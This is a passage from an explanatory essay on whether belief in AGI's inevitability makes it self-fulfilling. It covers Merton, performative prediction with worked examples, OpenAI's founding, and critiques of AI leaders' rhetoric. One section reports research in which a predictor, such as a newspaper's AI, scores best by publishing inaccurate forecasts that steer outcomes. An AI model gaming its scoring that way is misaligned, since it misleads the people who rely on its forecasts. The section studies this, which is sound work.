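Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead adds to the gap in the payroll data but is not unemployed. The payroll figures favour Heilbroner's view that a new technology changes the kinds of worker employers want, and suggest that this can begin within a few years. The unemployment figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change. Neither set of figures tests the argument for explosive growth, which concerns AI that can replace experienced workers as well as beginners.

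The studies also cover less than four years since the release of ChatGPT. An economist who examined American factories in 1886, four years after Edison's first power stations, would have found almost no effect of electricity on output or jobs. That finding would have been correct, but equally consistent with electricity later transforming industry or never mattering much.

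## Can belief that AGI is inevitable help to bring it about?

Companies and governments are spending enormous sums on AI, partly because they expect AGI to arrive. If that spending makes AGI more likely, the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Robert Merton defined the term as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to collapse and rush to withdraw their money. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Karl Popper later called the same idea the "Oedipus effect".

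Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. This may be too strict for AGI, because the belief that AGI is coming may have been true from the start. In a looser sense, a forecast is self-fulfilling if it raises the chance of what it predicts. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". For example, a warning that AI will soon be dangerous could prove wrong because it persuaded governments to slow AI down.

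### When a published forecast can be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast and change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain this reply with a response function, which gives the outcome that would follow each possible forecast. The forecaster has to find a forecast that matches the outcome it would lead to.

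Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of AGI by some date attracts investment, and that this makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

| Published probability | True probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

An accurate forecast must satisfy *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so 0.2*p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5. If the forecaster instead published a probability of zero, the actual probability would be 10%, so the other 40 percentage points depend on the forecast.

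Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the forecast. The true probability cannot be below a published forecast of 0% or above one of 100%, so somewhere in that range it must equal the forecast.

If a forecast can trigger a sudden change in policy, it may be impossible to publish an accurate one. Suppose a government will restrict AI if the published probability of AGI reaches 50%, and the true probability is 70% without restrictions and 20% with them. Any published forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

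Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. If investors in the first example react only half as strongly, the true probability is 0.1 + 0.4*p*, and the accurate forecast is about 17%. If the forecaster published 50%, the true probability would be 30%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

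A forecaster may also have a reason to publish an inaccurate forecast. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the published probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, the accurate forecast of 50% has the highest expected penalty of any forecast, 0.25. Publishing 100% makes AGI 90% likely, so the expected penalty is only 0.10. Publishing 0% has the same expected penalty.

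*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of accuracy and still have the worst possible expected loss. A good score can therefore come from understanding the world or from influencing it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering.

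### Two forecasts that would both come true

Investors might ignore AGI when forecasts make it seem remote, increase investment sharply once it looks likely, and slow down when extra money no longer helps much. Their response to the forecast then follows an S-shaped curve, which can allow more than one accurate forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability *p*, the true probability is:

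*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The published and true probabilities are equal at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the same curve described AGI, and a forecaster repeatedly replaced the published forecast with the true probability that resulted from publishing it.

| Revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 48% | 72% |
| 3 | 41% | 76% |
| 5 | 32% | 80% |
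| 7 | 21% | 84% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |

The first series heads towards 10% and the second towards 90%. Both forecasts are stable because revisions correct small errors. The 60% forecast is accurate but unstable because even a small error grows with each revision. The two series involve the same technology and differ only in the initial belief.

Belief in AGI would reinforce itself most strongly if investors who follow one another controlled most of the money. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. An investor who funds an AI company because they expect other investors to keep funding it is a tracker, while one who avoids AI because the field is crowded is a hermit. If everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, that forecast can be correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one.

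### From promises to spending

The sociology of expectations studies how beliefs about future technologies influence what people do now. One of its founders, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, described in 1993 how a promise can turn into a requirement. A researcher promises a result to win funding, and once funders and competitors accept that the result is achievable, the researcher has to deliver it and others feel they must pursue it. Moore's law worked partly this way for chipmakers. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) summarises the general idea that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

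OpenAI's history fits this description. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Ten years later the company raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, in what was then the largest funding round for a private technology company (Belsunces Gonçalves 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). Altman's email is good evidence that belief in inevitability influenced the decision to start OpenAI. The funding is weaker evidence of that belief's influence, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users and investors could have wanted a share of its revenue.

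Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They build on Vernor Vinge's point that people who expect superintelligent machines will compete to build them first. They add that admitting how uncertain AGI is would give governments and companies more room to influence its development. Their argument is plausible, but they did not study how any company or government decided what to spend.

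The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a technology. Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the United States to act because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany gave up any serious attempt in 1942, but the Americans did not know this and kept expanding their own project. Late in 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The work continued after the belief that started it had been corrected, because by then the United States had built huge factories and was still fighting Japan.

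Belief can also fail to produce a technology. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration launched in the 1980s. Officials spent about a billion dollars on it because they hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme missed its own goals because the computers and methods of the time were not good enough. A bank can fail just because depositors act on a rumour, but investors in AGI also need researchers to solve the remaining problems.

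### What critics found in company leaders' words

Several critics have examined how AI companies talk about AGI. Barkett closely compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Amodei's is about ten times as long and much more cautious in tone, but Barkett found four techniques in both:

- The writer appears to stand apart from AI hype and then makes sweeping predictions.
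- The writer presents AGI as the next stage of human progress.
- The writer admits risks but gives them little weight in the conclusion.
- The writer makes AI companies seem essential to a good future without discussing their commercial interests.

Barkett argues that two competitors with different attitudes to risk would be unlikely to write so similarly unless their position in the industry encouraged it. This is suggestive, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett did not compare them with essays by leaders in other industries.

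The evidence that both men present AGI as inevitable is also uneven. Altman described a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", but he wrote that it was paved with "compute, energy, and human will", all of which people can withhold. The passage by Amodei that Barkett relies on most is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei wrote that humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there faster. That claim is about the direction of politics and has little bearing on whether AGI must arrive.

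Belsunces Gonçalves sorted the uncertainties in a wider range of statements by AGI's promoters into nine kinds, including what AGI means, when it will come and how it will make money. He calls the result "deep hype", meaning promises so large and distant that people can hardly check them. People can keep believing a vague promise after a disappointment, because its supporters can change the date or the definition. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI partly by whether it could earn $100 billion in profits, which is very different from matching human abilities.

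This is a reasonable criticism of undefined promises, but it does not apply to every forecast of AGI, since some forecasters have published dates and numbers that others can score. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible and almost entirely speculative. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have made that view much harder to defend.

The AI Now Institute is more concerned with politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its supposed benefits to justify almost any harm or expense today. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate. He doubted that people could cooperate well enough to solve climate change and thought AI had a better chance. The institute also argues that people who warn of an AI catastrophe help the industry, because they too make AI sound immensely powerful.

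Such language has influenced policy before. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) describes how powerful Americans in the mid-twentieth century used the word "agribusiness" to make industrial farming seem inevitable. Dotson considers this one reason the government came to favour large farming companies. The growth of those companies then seemed to confirm that farming could not have developed differently. He calls this a vicious circle, in which people who think technology is beyond their control leave decisions to experts and businesses, and then see even less sign of public control.

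### Measuring the effect of belief

None of these studies measures how much talk of inevitability changes investment or policy in AI. Barkett says that analysing a text cannot show how readers respond to it, and recommends studying its audiences and following companies' claims over time. Schmidt's remark does not show that any official approved a data centre because of his argument.

Researchers would need to measure how much a forecast changes spending and how much that spending changes the chance of AGI. To measure the first effect, they could give investors or officials different forecasts at random and compare their decisions. They could also read internal emails and investment memos to see whether people mentioned AGI or only the sales they expected.

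To test whether AGI forecasts influence investment, researchers could look for a natural experiment in which a well-known forecast changed for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as the correction of a calculation error. If investment then changed more in companies pursuing AGI than in other software companies, the forecast probably had some influence. A correlation between forecasts and spending would not be enough to show this, because an impressive new model can affect both.

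The second effect is harder to measure, but its size could matter a great deal. Suppose the true probability of AGI by some date is either 0.1 + 0.8*p* or 0.45 + 0.1*p*, where *p* is the probability everyone assigns to it. In both cases, 50% is the only forecast that would be accurate if everyone believed it. But if everyone believed AGI had no chance of arriving by then, the true probability would fall to 10% in the first case and only to 45% in the second.

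Belief also magnifies the effects of other changes. If a technical advance adds one percentage point to the true probability at every value of *p*, the accurate forecast rises to 55% in the first case and to about 51% in the second. A forecaster who knew only that 50% was accurate could not tell which case applied.

### Real pressures and convenient claims

Some critics hope that people will have more control over AI once they stop believing it is inevitable. Merton thought that questioning the belief behind a self-fulfilling prophecy could stop it, but he doubted that education alone would be enough. Allan Dafoe's defence of determinism suggests that if the pressures behind a technology are real, critics who deny them will send reformers to work on the wrong problem.

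If two AI companies are racing only because each wrongly thinks the other is ahead, accurate information could slow them both down, just as reassuring depositors can save a sound bank from a run. If each really would lose its customers by waiting, they need an enforceable agreement to slow down, just as an insolvent bank needs money and not only reassured depositors.

Critics also point out that belief in AGI helps the companies building it, since it attracts investors and may discourage regulation. This does not make the belief false, and Barkett says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

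A claim that AGI is near is weak evidence when the speaker benefits from making it. Suppose an executive would have a 95% chance of saying that AGI is near if it were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is near should raise that only to about 54% after hearing the executive say so. Test results and checked proofs are much better evidence, because a company cannot produce them just by wanting investment.

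### Foreseeable without being inevitable

A self-fulfilling forecast can be correct even if the outcome was avoidable. On the S-shaped curve, a published forecast of a 90% chance of AGI would be accurate if people believed it, and so would a forecast of 10%. Merton warned that a prophet will cite what happened "as proof that he was right from the very beginning".

AGI's arrival would confirm a prediction that it was coming, but would not show that it had been inevitable. To be inevitable, AGI would have to arrive sooner or later even if investors and governments had thought it unlikely and spent their money on something else.
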